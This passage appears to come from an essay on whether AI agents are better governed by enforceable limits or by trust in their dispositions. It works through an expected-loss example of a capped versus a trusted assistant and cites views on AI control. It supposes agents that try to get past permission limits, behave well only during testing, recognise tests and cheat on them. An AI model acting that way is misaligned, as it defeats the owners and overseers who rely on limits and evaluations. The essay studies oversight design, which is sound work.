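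Some limits hold up better than others as agents become more capable. A filter that inspects outgoing messages has to detect whatever trick the agent invents, so it becomes less reliable as agents improve. No agent can steal a password that was never created, although a capable one may find another password or persuade someone to create the missing one. Noyan argues from his small permission model that the software enforcing a limit doesn't always have to be as capable as the agent, but he didn't test this against an agent that was trying to escape.

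Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with AI's capabilities, given the right investments and policies. In 2025, they based much of their confidence on the view that AI systems would not become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI. That could still be true, since a security team can use the same models as its opponent. But they have since admitted that they underestimated AI's progress in hacking, the skill that matters most for getting past a barrier.

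### A choice between two systems

Suppose the owner has to choose between two assistants. One has a good record and full access to the firm's accounts. The other has a bad record, and the bank lets it pay out no more than £1,000 a month. In this invented example, the well-behaved assistant has a 0.1% chance each month of a failure that costs £200,000, so the expected loss is £200. The badly behaved one tries to do harm in 10% of months. An attempt costs £1,000 if the limit holds and £200,000 if it doesn't. If e is the chance that an attempt gets past the limit, the expected monthly loss is

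0.1 × [(1 − e) × £1,000 + e × £200,000]

A more capable assistant gets past the limit more often:

| Capability | Chance that an attempt succeeds (e) | Well disposed, wide access | Badly disposed, narrow access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | £200 | £120 |
| High | 5% | £200 | £1,095 |

The owner should choose the badly behaved assistant at low capability, in line with the principle, and the well-behaved one at high capability, in line with Russell's argument. The two are equally good choices when about one attempt in 200 gets past the limit.

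The bottom row may understate the expected loss from the badly behaved assistant, because an agent that escapes can also damage other organisations, and the loss could then exceed £200,000. But the figure for the well-behaved assistant is right only if the owner has judged it correctly. If there is a 5% chance that it is as bad as the other and behaved well only during testing, its expected loss rises to 0.95 × £200 + 0.05 × £20,000, or £1,190. Narrow access is then the cheaper choice even at high capability.

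More capable models may also be better at recognising tests, so the chance of misjudging them could rise along with the chance that they escape. Which assistant is safer at high capability depends on which chance rises faster, and nobody has measured either well enough to tell. Russell's argument shows that containment weakens as models become more capable, but relying on their dispositions is an improvement only if our knowledge of those dispositions doesn't worsen as fast.

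An owner with a free choice would pick the well-behaved assistant and give it narrow access. Even if each of its failures included an attempt to get past the limit, the expected loss would be about £1 a month at low capability and £11 at high capability. He would have to weigh the lower loss against the work that an assistant with wider access could do for him.

### How much of the principle survives

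Dispositions matter for almost any agent worth using. A firm wants an agent to use judgment within its permissions, and a sufficiently capable agent with bad dispositions may not stay within them.

The rule that limits should never depend on dispositions needs an exception for cases where no suitable limit is available. Anthropic says that when defences in the environment are missing, the defences in the model have to "pick up the slack", and it designed Claude Code's auto mode for that purpose. A firm in this position should grant only access whose misuse it could tolerate. Firms shouldn't rely on good behaviour where an enforceable limit would let the work go ahead without undue burden. Governments follow much the same rule with people, who still need a reason to see each secret file after they receive a clearance.

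Whether to work on limits next depends on who is doing the work. In the example of the two assistants, the expected loss is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the average damage, so halving either one halves the loss. It makes sense to start with whichever is easier to reduce. The owner of the small firm can't retrain a model, but he can ask his bank for a payment cap in an afternoon. He should improve permissions first, and so should most firms in 2026, probably.

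That advantage doesn't last. Lowering the cap from £5,000 to £2,500 halves the most he can lose in a month, but he may also have to approve dozens more payments. Moving to a better-behaved model may then be less work. Newer models often do better in their developers' tests, and a customer can usually change models without training anything.

A developer can limit a model's tools and try to control its beliefs, and can also change the software and instructions around it. In the cyber tests that OpenAI repeated after July, changing the software and instructions could greatly reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 thesis in a way their phishing example didn't, because even the models' tendency to misbehave depended heavily on how people deployed them.

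Their later claim, that additional investment in control is likely to achieve more than additional investment in alignment, is plausible for a developer that has neglected basic precautions, as OpenAI had before July. It is less convincing for one that has already closed the obvious holes, because further hardening would yield less. Cotra expects the remaining holes to become easier for agents to find. She wants a new science and minimum standards so that models are no longer motivated to cheat on tests. Qinghua Lu, a member of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, asks for assurance that covers "both the AI itself and the system around it" and remains effective as agents improve. A developer could test for this before each increase in a model's capability by checking whether its limits would hold against the new model.
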